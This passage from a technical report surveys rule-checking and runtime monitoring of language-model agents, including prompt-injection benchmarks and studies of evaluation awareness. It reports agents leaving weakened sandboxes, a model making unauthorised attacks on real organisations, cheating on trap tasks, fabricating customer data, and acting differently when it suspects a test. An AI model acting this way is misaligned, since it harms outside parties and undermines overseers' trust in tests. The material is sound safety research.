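The stated confidence also holds only for a single test of a fixed policy. A policy that fails in more than 1% of runs has at most a 1% chance of passing by luck. When a program tests one policy after another until one passes, these chances add up, so the confidence in the policy it returns can be lower than 99%.

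Curcio and colleagues tried their policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor, including in wind from a large fan. The final policies worked on both machines, and those trained with random noise were the steadiest. The linear controller failed on the quadrotor in the wind. A cart policy from the first stage of training passed its statistical test in simulation but could not balance the real pole. That policy was trained without noise, and the test covered only the simulator's dynamics.

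## Writing and checking rules for language-model agents

Most of the proofs so far relied on a model of the environment, such as the grid's transition table or a formula for a robot's motion. Nobody has such a model for an agent that answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. Testers can still write exact rules for such an agent, but they usually have to check those rules one run at a time.

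### What changes when the policy is a language model

The state of a language-model agent is mostly text, made up of the run's history and the contents of the databases and files it can access.

There is also no transition rule to calculate with. What follows a tool call may depend on what a customer types or what a web page contains that day. The model usually samples its text at random, so the same request can lead to different tool calls. The tasks are also more open-ended than moving a robot to a goal cell. An agent may settle a complaint with a refund or a replacement, and both may be acceptable.

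Testers can therefore rarely compute a reachable set. For systems with unknown or inaccessible internals, Gianola and colleagues recommend monitoring, which means checking the runs that actually happen. A monitor can prove that one run broke a rule, but conclusions about other runs require many samples. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 1% after 300 independent clean runs.

Some systems recover part of a model. ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), reduces recorded runs to symbolic states, learns a Markov chain from them, and uses the chain to predict violations. Its predictions are useful only if later runs resemble the recorded ones.

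*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that write their whole plan as a short program before they act. Its checker turns the program into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it. The machine leaves out the conditions of branches and loops, so the checker must allow for either branch. As in reachability analysis, this over-approximation can lead it to reject a safe plan. The proof covers the order of the tool calls and where their inputs come from, but not what the tools do when they run.

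### From tool calls to a verdict

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, describe RAS-Eval, a system that checks temporal-logic rules on an agent's runs. The general procedure has five steps:

1. Record every tool call and every result as a separate event, in order.
2. Determine which facts are true at each event, such as "this call opens a customer record".
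3. Write the rules as temporal formulas over these facts.
4. Evaluate the formulas on the finished run, or compile them into a monitor that follows the run live.
5. Run the agent on many varied tasks and report each violation with the step where it occurred.

For the fourth step, RAS-Eval uses an existing model checker and represents the recorded run as a machine with only one path, which goes through the events in order and then stays in a final state forever. The model checker receives only the list of steps at which each fact is true, and none of the text.

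As an example, suppose an agent must not read a customer record before it has authenticated the user. Let *read* be true when the agent calls the tool that opens a record, and *auth* when the authentication tool reports success. The formula is

$$(\neg\mathit{read}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{auth})\ \vee\ \mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{read}$$

The part after "or" covers runs in which the agent never opens a record, for example because the customer only asked about opening hours. Without it, those runs would fail because "until" requires *auth* to become true eventually.

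| Step | Passing run | Verdict | Failing run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call: authenticate customer 17 | Inconclusive | Call: authenticate customer 17 | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Result: success (*auth*) | True | Result: wrong code | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Call: open record 17 (*read*) | True | Call: open record 17 (*read*) | False |
| 4 | Result: the record | True | Result: the record | False |

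In the passing run, *auth* becomes true at step 2 and *read* is false before that, so the part before "or" holds. In the failing run, that part fails because *auth* is never true, and the part after "or" fails because *read* is true at step 3. A live monitor that checks calls before they run could stop the agent at step 3.

The verdict depends on how the tester defines *auth*. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a call breaks the rule unless the agent called the authentication tool earlier. A tester who checked only for the authentication call would pass the failing run above, because the agent did call the tool.

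The formula also passes a run in which the agent authenticates customer 17 and then opens the record of customer 18. To exclude this, the rule has to apply to each customer separately:

$$\forall c:\ \mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{read}(c)\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{auth}(c)\big)$$

The operator $\mathsf{O}$ ("once") means that something is true now or was true at an earlier step. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic with both this operator and variables such as $c$. The logic can also include time windows, so a rule can make a customer's consent expire after 24 hours.

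Past-time operators suit live monitoring because the verdict at each step depends only on what has already happened. TemporalGuard, a system that Cohen, Havelund and colleagues presented in July 2026, applies past-time rules to conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as enforcing them on everything said so far.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) rewrite the formula after every step instead of compiling a monitor in advance. The new formula is the requirement on the rest of the run. The authentication formula stays the same until the agent either authenticates the user, which makes it "true", or opens a record first, which makes it "false". This method makes it easy to add a rule during a run, and a person can read the current formula to see what the agent still has to do.

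### Permitted actions, finished tasks and repetition

For a language-model agent, a list of permitted actions and files takes the place of the safe set. If $A$ is the set of permitted tools, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\bigvee_{u\notin A}\mathit{call}_u$$

This means the agent never calls a tool outside $A$. But a permitted tool can still have a forbidden effect. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. The script secretly creates a forbidden directory, and a later clean-up step deletes it. The log records only that the agent ran a script, and the files look normal at the end.

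RAS-Eval therefore also inspects the environment during the run. To keep this practical, it looks only at the files and values that the rules mention. Fu and colleagues tested this on 800 tasks in which an attacker tried to make the agent do harm. The rules detected a forbidden effect in 93.8% of runs with inspections throughout, 73.9% with only a final inspection, and 47.0% when they were applied to tool calls alone. The difference was largest for attacks hidden in downloaded skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. Inspections throughout the run detected 94.5% of these, while a final inspection detected only 20.0%.

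The counterpart of reaching the goal from every start state is completing the task from every equivalent wording or starting condition. On a single run, a formula can require the agent to finish what it starts. Nikolaou and colleagues use this rule for an agent that handles security alerts:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{create\_ticket}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}(\mathit{resolve}\vee\mathit{escalate})\big)$$

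The "or" allows two acceptable outcomes. The tester rephrases the request and checks the same completion formula on every version, much as Valle and colleagues replaced verbs with synonyms in their robot tests. If the agent completes the task under one wording, the task was possible, so a failure under an equivalent wording was avoidable.

If an agent completes a task under one wording and fails under another, that doesn't show that the wording caused the failure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time under either wording will succeed with one and fail with the other in 18% of tests that run each wording once. The tester needs to run each wording repeatedly to tell whether the wording affects the success rate.

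The choice of score can also hide unfinished tasks. RAS-Eval has about five completion rules per task, and its completion rate is the average share of these rules that the agent satisfies. An agent that satisfies four of five rules on every task would score 80% without completing any task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completes it correctly and the run satisfies the safety rule.

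The ban on cycles needs a new definition because the agent's history never repeats. A tester could call a step *stuck* if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result, and no file or record has changed in between. Forbidding every *stuck* step would be too strict, since an agent may reasonably check on a long computation more than once. A limit such as five *stuck* steps in an hour is more reasonable, and the time windows in Kekatos and colleagues' logic suit it. Unlike a repeated state on the grid, exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the agent would have continued forever, because a random choice might have ended the repetition.

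### Generated tasks and recorded runs

Testing rules for tool calls requires test cases, as any property-based testing does. RAS-Eval's generator picks a random combination of 3 to 15 tools, and a language model writes a request and a set of files that should require exactly those tools. An agent then attempts the task. If the agent uses a different set of tools, the model revises the task up to five times before abandoning it. Fu and colleagues selected 200 ordinary tasks from the results.

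This procedure ensures that the tasks are workable, but it also filters out some hard ones. The generator discards a task if the agent trying it out keeps choosing the wrong tools, even though other agents may fail at such tasks too.

For the 800 attack tasks, another agent hid malicious instructions or code in a tool's results, description or code, or in a skill. It revised unsuccessful attacks up to 18 times, and Fu and colleagues kept the most effective versions. As with a fuzzer's test cases, the share of successful attacks therefore does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

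Testers can also check runs that others have recorded. Kekatos and colleagues did this with runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. They wrote five general rules that require approval before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on agents using GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%).

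The false alarms came mainly from gaps in the records. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve payments too. A simple list of risky words would have given the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve specific fields for each event so that rules about earlier events can be checked.

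For agents that control a body, usually in simulation, a violation can arise before the agent acts. *SENTINEL* (2025) separately checks how the agent interprets a safety requirement, the plan it makes and the actions it carries out, so a tester can tell an agent that misunderstood the rule from one that understood it but planned badly. It is tested in VirtualHome and AI2-THOR, two simulated household environments. *LogicGuard* (2025) compiles rules into automata and checks each action against them, in household tasks and in the game *Minecraft*.

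### When another model supplies the facts

A program can read a tool's name from a log, but it can't easily detect whether an agent "warmly greeted the customer". For facts like this, Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label which are true at each step, and the temporal formula determines the verdict from those labels. They prove that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is always correct if the labels are perfect.

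Even small error rates in a language model's labels add up over a run. If a labeler is wrong about a fact 1% of the time, independently at each step, a run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one error. For the authentication rule, one false *auth* label at the start of a run would hide every later violation.

The alternative is to give a language model the whole run and ask whether the agent broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on agents that delivered packages, cooked meals in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. Small models used as labelers matched or outperformed much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was apparently with the order of events.

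A second experiment tested this directly. Models read artificial lists of events and had to decide whether event B ever followed event A. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and at larger distances they did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule well at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but became less accurate with distance when the rule was more complicated.

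These results probably understate what current judges can do. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and they had no tools in the second experiment. A judge that can run code could write its own monitor. The first comparison also favoured the labelers somewhat, because its correct answers came from the same temporal algorithm with perfect labels.

Fu and colleagues tested how stable judges' verdicts are with what amounts to a metamorphic test. They edited the records of 800 runs without changing what the agent had done, and checked whether the verdicts changed. One judge was a language model that read the record, and the other was an agent that could also inspect the files. The table shows how often each changed its verdict.

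| Edit to the record | Model judge: task completed? | Model judge: attack succeeded? | Agent judge: task completed? | Agent judge: attack succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a claim that all went well | 16.0% | 10.1% | 13.9% | 15.9% |
| Added a claim of failure | 17.5% | 10.5% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| Shortened the record | 21.5% | 11.9% | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Removed the agent's reasoning | 16.6% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 16.4% |
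| At least one of the four | 38.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% | 40.9% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that wording influences the judges, but some of the changes in verdicts may be random, because the comparison has no control in which a judge reads the same record twice. The added claims barely changed the totals. The model judge found successful attacks in 70.1% of the original records, 70.9% of those with a claim that all went well and 67.9% of those with a claim of failure. Whether wording or chance changed the verdicts, a single verdict from such a judge is unreliable.

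By design, the verdicts of RAS-Eval's rule checks never changed, because none of the edits affected the recorded events. This makes the checks repeatable but doesn't show that the rules are right. One check took about 0.3 seconds, while the model judge took 37 to 59 seconds per run. Repeating the check after every event would take 7 to 11 seconds per run.

Simple programs make labeling errors too. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching for keywords such as "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the names of unrelated tools for Slack, a workplace chat service. After they corrected this and a similar mistake, the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one recorded run, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The rule passes because of the tool's name, even though the name doesn't show that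 anyone gave permission.

The temporal part was much more dependable. On a second set of 483 recorded attacks, four separate monitoring programs flagged the same 347. They all received the same facts, so their agreement doesn't show whether those facts were correct.

Attackers can also supply false facts. Kekatos and colleagues tried rules that check where a payment's recipient came from, for instance whether the account number had appeared earlier in the run. One line planted in text the agent reads defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter rule, which required the number to come from the specific lookup that should have produced it, stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

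### Translating rules from plain language

Companies write their policies in plain language, so the policies must be translated into formulas. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) used a series of prompts to have a language model turn a written rule into a past-time formula and then into a working monitor. The model checked its own output along the way.

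A translation can be a valid formula and still have the wrong meaning. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. These figures don't directly measure translation into temporal logic. They also rate the evidence for seven of the survey's nine main claims as very low in certainty, usually because the claim rests on one or two studies.

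Nikolaou and colleagues make the task easier by having the model choose from ten templates, such as "$b$ only after $a$" or "$a$ requires $b$ eventually", and fill in the names of tools. Ordinary code then produces the formula. They tested this on 97 AgentDojo tasks and also asked four models to write formulas freely. The table shows the number of tasks for which every formula was valid and used only existing names.

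| Method | Tasks with only usable formulas |
|---|---|
| Free formulas, GPT-4.1 nano | 12 of 97 |
| Free formulas, GPT-4.1 mini | 79 of 97 |
| Free formulas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 of 97 |
| Free formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 of 97 |
| Templates, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 of 97 |

With the better models, templates therefore offered little advantage in producing usable formulas. Whether the formulas have the right meaning is harder to measure. For 85 of the 97 tasks (87.6%), the templates named exactly the right set of tools that change something, such as one that sends a message. This score doesn't cover the order of the calls or the conditions for making them, so it isn't comparable with the figures for PDDL.

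RAS-Eval's generator has a model write the formulas and test them. The model wrote 956 completion rules for the 200 ordinary tasks and ran an agent on each task. If a run seemed successful but broke a rule, the model assessed whether the rule was too strict. This helps when a task has several good solutions, but a model that mistakes a bad run for a good one may weaken a correct rule.

Fu and colleagues then spot-checked the rules by hand and revised 128 of them, mostly because they were too strict. They also compared generated rules with AgentDojo's own checks. The verdicts agreed in 95.2% of cases on whether an attack had succeeded, but in only 84.5% on whether the agent had completed its task. Some of the disagreements arose because AgentDojo's checks often require particular words in the agent's final answer.

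A tester can check a translated rule by running it on cases with known verdicts. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for 20 requirements, each with one plan that met the requirement and one that broke it. The generated formulas classified all 40 plans correctly.

The value of such tests depends on the bad cases they include. In another of their examples, a user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The generated formula requires only that changing the password remain possible after the check. A plan that always changes the password satisfies this formula, as does one that changes it only when nothing looks suspicious. No formula over their finite-state machine could distinguish the second plan from the correct one, because the machine leaves out branch conditions.

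## What rule checks have found in language-model agents

Most benchmarks for language-model agents report the share of tasks completed, which is an average. A few studies measure how often an agent succeeds on every attempt, completes a task without breaking a rule, repeats itself or leaves its permitted environment.

### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to change bookings or orders while following written rules, such as those about refunds. The benchmark introduced pass^k, the chance that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

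Two agents that both complete 90% of tasks on average can have different pass^8 scores. An agent that completes every task with probability 90% has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%, while an agent that always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The measure therefore separates an erratic agent from one that reliably lacks a particular skill.

To estimate pass^k, the tester makes $n$ attempts at each task, counts the successes $c$, and calculates what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contain only successes:

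$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, the estimate for $k=3$ is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the mean of its cube.

*E-Bench* (July 2026) applied the measure to 11 models on tasks that change data in software products, and gave no credit for partly correct changes. The models completed 54.6% of tasks on average. Kimi-K3 had the highest average, 73.8%. The table groups the tasks by how many of three attempts succeeded.

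| Model | All three | One or two | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

If all tasks had been equally hard for Kimi-K3, it would have succeeded three times in a row on 40% of them. The actual figure was higher because its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. On more than a quarter of the tasks, though, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

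*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tasks to South-East Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate. For Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench*, this ratio is 0.80, which can be read as an 80% chance that, after one success on a task, two more attempts would both succeed. The ratio needs to be read alongside the average, because an agent that completes only one easy task in ten, but completes it every time, scores 1.

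Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gives agents analytical tasks in three groups, labelled go, divert and stop. On the divert tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, reached 11.1%. On the stop tasks, GPT-6-astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means that it got each task right on all three attempts or on none.

Three successes in three attempts are also weak evidence that an agent will always complete a task. By the calculation behind the rule of three, such an agent could still fail the task as much as 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. The pass^3 scores are still useful for comparing agents.

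### Safe and successful at the same time

*τ-bench* decides whether a task succeeded by comparing the final contents of the database with the correct ones. An agent can therefore succeed while breaking the rules on the way. The safe success rate, mentioned earlier, excludes such runs. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be 1 if it breaks at least one safety rule. Then

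$$\text{SSR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(1-v_i)$$

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate in March on 165 *τ-bench* tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The rules required the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, to get explicit confirmation before an irreversible step, and never to make up data such as a customer number. A program checked the recorded runs against these rules.

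They compared ordinary agents with agents that had a verifier, a second copy of the same model that reviewed each action before it took effect. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last version through. In one design, the verifier relied on general checks of correctness, and in a second, it also had the domain's safety rules. The table compares the ordinary agents with those in the second design.

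| Model and design | Airline: success | Airline: safe success | Shop: success | Shop: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no verifier | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, verifier with rules | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, no verifier | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, verifier with rules | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed more than a fifth of the tasks, but it broke a rule in all of those runs. In one run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up an account under a made-up name and postcode, which the test system accepted, and the agent received full marks.

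The study's best-known result is that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The 94% is the highest interception rate that Sah and colleagues report, for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. Yet their later check found made-up data in 93.7% of that model's shop runs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the later check counted different things as violations.

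Safe success was less than 5% with blocking but even lower without it, between 0% and 2.6%, so the low figure does not show that blocking made the agents useless. Overall success was also low in every design, so even perfect obedience to the rules could not have raised safe success above 29%. The verifier's clearest drawback was added computation, since agents with one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

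Allowing more turns didn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%. Raising it as far as 80 brought no further improvement, and safe success stayed at about zero.

Dantas and colleagues report that no independent team has replicated the study, and they rate the certainty of its main finding as very low. Sah and colleagues themselves warn that much larger models may recover better after a block. The study shows that agents can succeed far more often than they succeed safely, but its percentages are a poor guide to how the strongest agents of late 2026 perform.

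### Repeated steps and repeated text

Since a language model's history never repeats, researchers count repeated text instead of repeated states. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) measures two kinds of loop, repeated numbers and repeated statements, and introduces LoopBench, a set of prompts that tend to trigger them. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning before it answers), looped in 29.3% of runs on LoopBench, compared with 2.5% and 3.3% on two ordinary benchmarks.

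The 29.3% figure therefore applies to difficult cases, like the failure rate of a game-playing agent tested at boundary states. In the study, larger models did not loop significantly less than smaller ones. Loops of repeated statements occurred mainly in reasoning models and hardly at all in models without reasoning training.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found a similar difference within model families. Reasoning versions of Qwen and Phi-4 looped a lot, while the ordinary versions looped very little. The paper suggests that the models learned to loop from training texts in which the writer often restates a point or returns to an earlier step. Light additional reinforcement learning left the amount of looping in Phi-4 roughly unchanged, as this explanation would predict, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

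There is less evidence about agents repeating actions than about agents repeating text. Sah and colleagues write that in nearly 85% of cases when an action was blocked, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. This is probably a count of failed runs more than of loops, because runs without any rejected action or tool error also failed 79% of the time, and those with only rejected actions failed 81% of the time.

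A more direct count gives a much lower rate. Of 2,414 series of consecutive rejections, more than 95% contained only one rejection, and only 28 (1.2%) reached the limit of three. In those 28, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so the agent had apparently got stuck. This count would miss an agent that repeated a useless action over several turns without the verifier objecting. To find those cases, a tester could apply the limit on *stuck* steps described earlier.

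### Staying inside the sandbox

Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks it can use. The safety property is that the agent never uses anything outside the sandbox. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested this property with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026) describes the tests in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

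The violation rate fell to about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's, but all three models lack the property. At 3.1% per scenario, an agent that faced 100 such scenarios independently would have a 96% chance of breaking the rule at least once. Scenarios with a weakened sandbox provide many opportunities to break the rule, so they are good for comparing models, but the 3.1% does not estimate how often the model would leave a sandbox in ordinary use.

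Such violations had real effects in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate for this exercise could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

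Much larger collections of runs have far lower rates, but these are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. To look for more, researchers searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the search flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

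The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but this failure rate does not apply to agents with internet access. The search deliberately covered many kinds of transcript, and an agent that cannot reach an outside system cannot break the rule. The rate should be calculated using only the runs in which a violation was possible. An earlier search concentrated on about 141,000 transcripts in which internet access seemed possible and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because the researchers had overlooked some of the runs with internet access. Counting the relevant runs accurately requires a reliable record of what each agent could reach.

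Violation rates also depend on the unit counted. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is one piece of model output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during a task. At 0.01% per completion, up to 1% of runs with 100 completions could contain such an action. Comparing this figure with 3.1% of scenarios would require using the same unit and the same definition of a violation for both.

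### Models that suspect a test

So far, this report has inferred behavior in real use from test results by assuming that the agent behaves the same way in both. A grid robot's moves do not depend on whether it is being tested, but a language model may detect that the description of its situation looks like a test and act differently.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This does not mean that the model believed it was being evaluated in all of those runs. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also describes the 96% as the share of runs in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

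Such suspicion can bias a test in either direction. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

A clean record is worrying if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent runs without a violation put the failure rate below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of those runs and might act differently in the rest, only 40 runs provide direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate without suspicion is then about 7%. If the model sometimes suspects a test without writing it down, fewer than 40 runs count.

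If the suspicion doesn't change what the model does, the 0.3% bound still applies. How much the suspicion changes the model's behavior therefore matters more than the 96%, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The largest reported effect comes from an informal experiment in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to the sandbox tests because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same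 underlying model with different safeguards.

On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited scoring flaws in a programming task that was not built as a trap. We would expect this if the model had learned to recognise traps, but a single task can't establish that it had. The author calls all of these findings very tentative.

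Anthropic's measurements also suggest that suspicion affects some decisions. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) objects that the company published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Suspicion could make a model act more carefully or more recklessly.

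Experiments with robots give a less clear picture. In *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. Suspicion of a test may not have caused this difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model more likely both to mention a test and to act safely. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, but it carried out the dangerous instruction.

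Compliance also seems to depend on what kind of test the model suspects it is in. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B on a set of safety tests. When the model reasoned that it was being tested on its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that its boundaries were being tested. They also inserted sentences expressing these suspicions into the model's reasoning in runs where it had shown none. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the wording of the thought was a cause.

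This uncertainty applies to the improvement since Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. A lower violation rate is compatible with both explanations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a practical consequence of this problem in an earlier case, where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

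### What testers can do about it

An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation weakens the evidence from a clean result more than the evidence from a violation. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) reran the cybersecurity exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

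Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. One method is to take real conversations, remove identifying details and have the new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that signs that the model suspected a test were at most 2.6 times as common in these conversations as in real use, compared with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment evaluations. But ordinary conversations rarely contain a tempting opportunity to break a rule, so thousands of realistic tests can still miss a rare violation.

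*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a variant that puts the rare situation into a realistic setting by adding a test request to the end of a real agent's run. It also cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell close to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. Earlier tests may therefore have caused some of the sabotage they measured. The study changed both factors together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

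A developer can check how suspicious a test looks without redesigning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, where it sometimes named the trick. Similar rates are reassuring, but the comparison can detect only suspicion that the model expresses.

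Another approach, steering, changes a model's internal activity during the test so that it acts less as if it were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work in which this moved outputs closer to those in real use. Zhuang and Aranguri's results suggest that steering could reduce a model's overall suspicion of being tested without changing the kind that affects safety, so a tester has to measure which kind has changed.

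The most direct response is to test whether suspicion changes behaviour. "The agent acts the same whether or not it thinks this is a test" is a hyperproperty. A metamorphic test can check it by running the same task many times with and without a cue that suggests a test, as in the Fable 5.2 experiment. A large difference in behaviour shows that the agent lacks the property. A small difference is harder to interpret if the task looked like a test even without the cue, because the agent may have been suspicious in both versions.

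A monitor on the agent's real runs checks the rule in actual use, so nobody has to infer from tests how the agent will behave. But it finds some violations only after they have happened, and many monitors rely partly on the agent's written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Rules about recorded tool calls can at least be checked without the agent's written reasoning.
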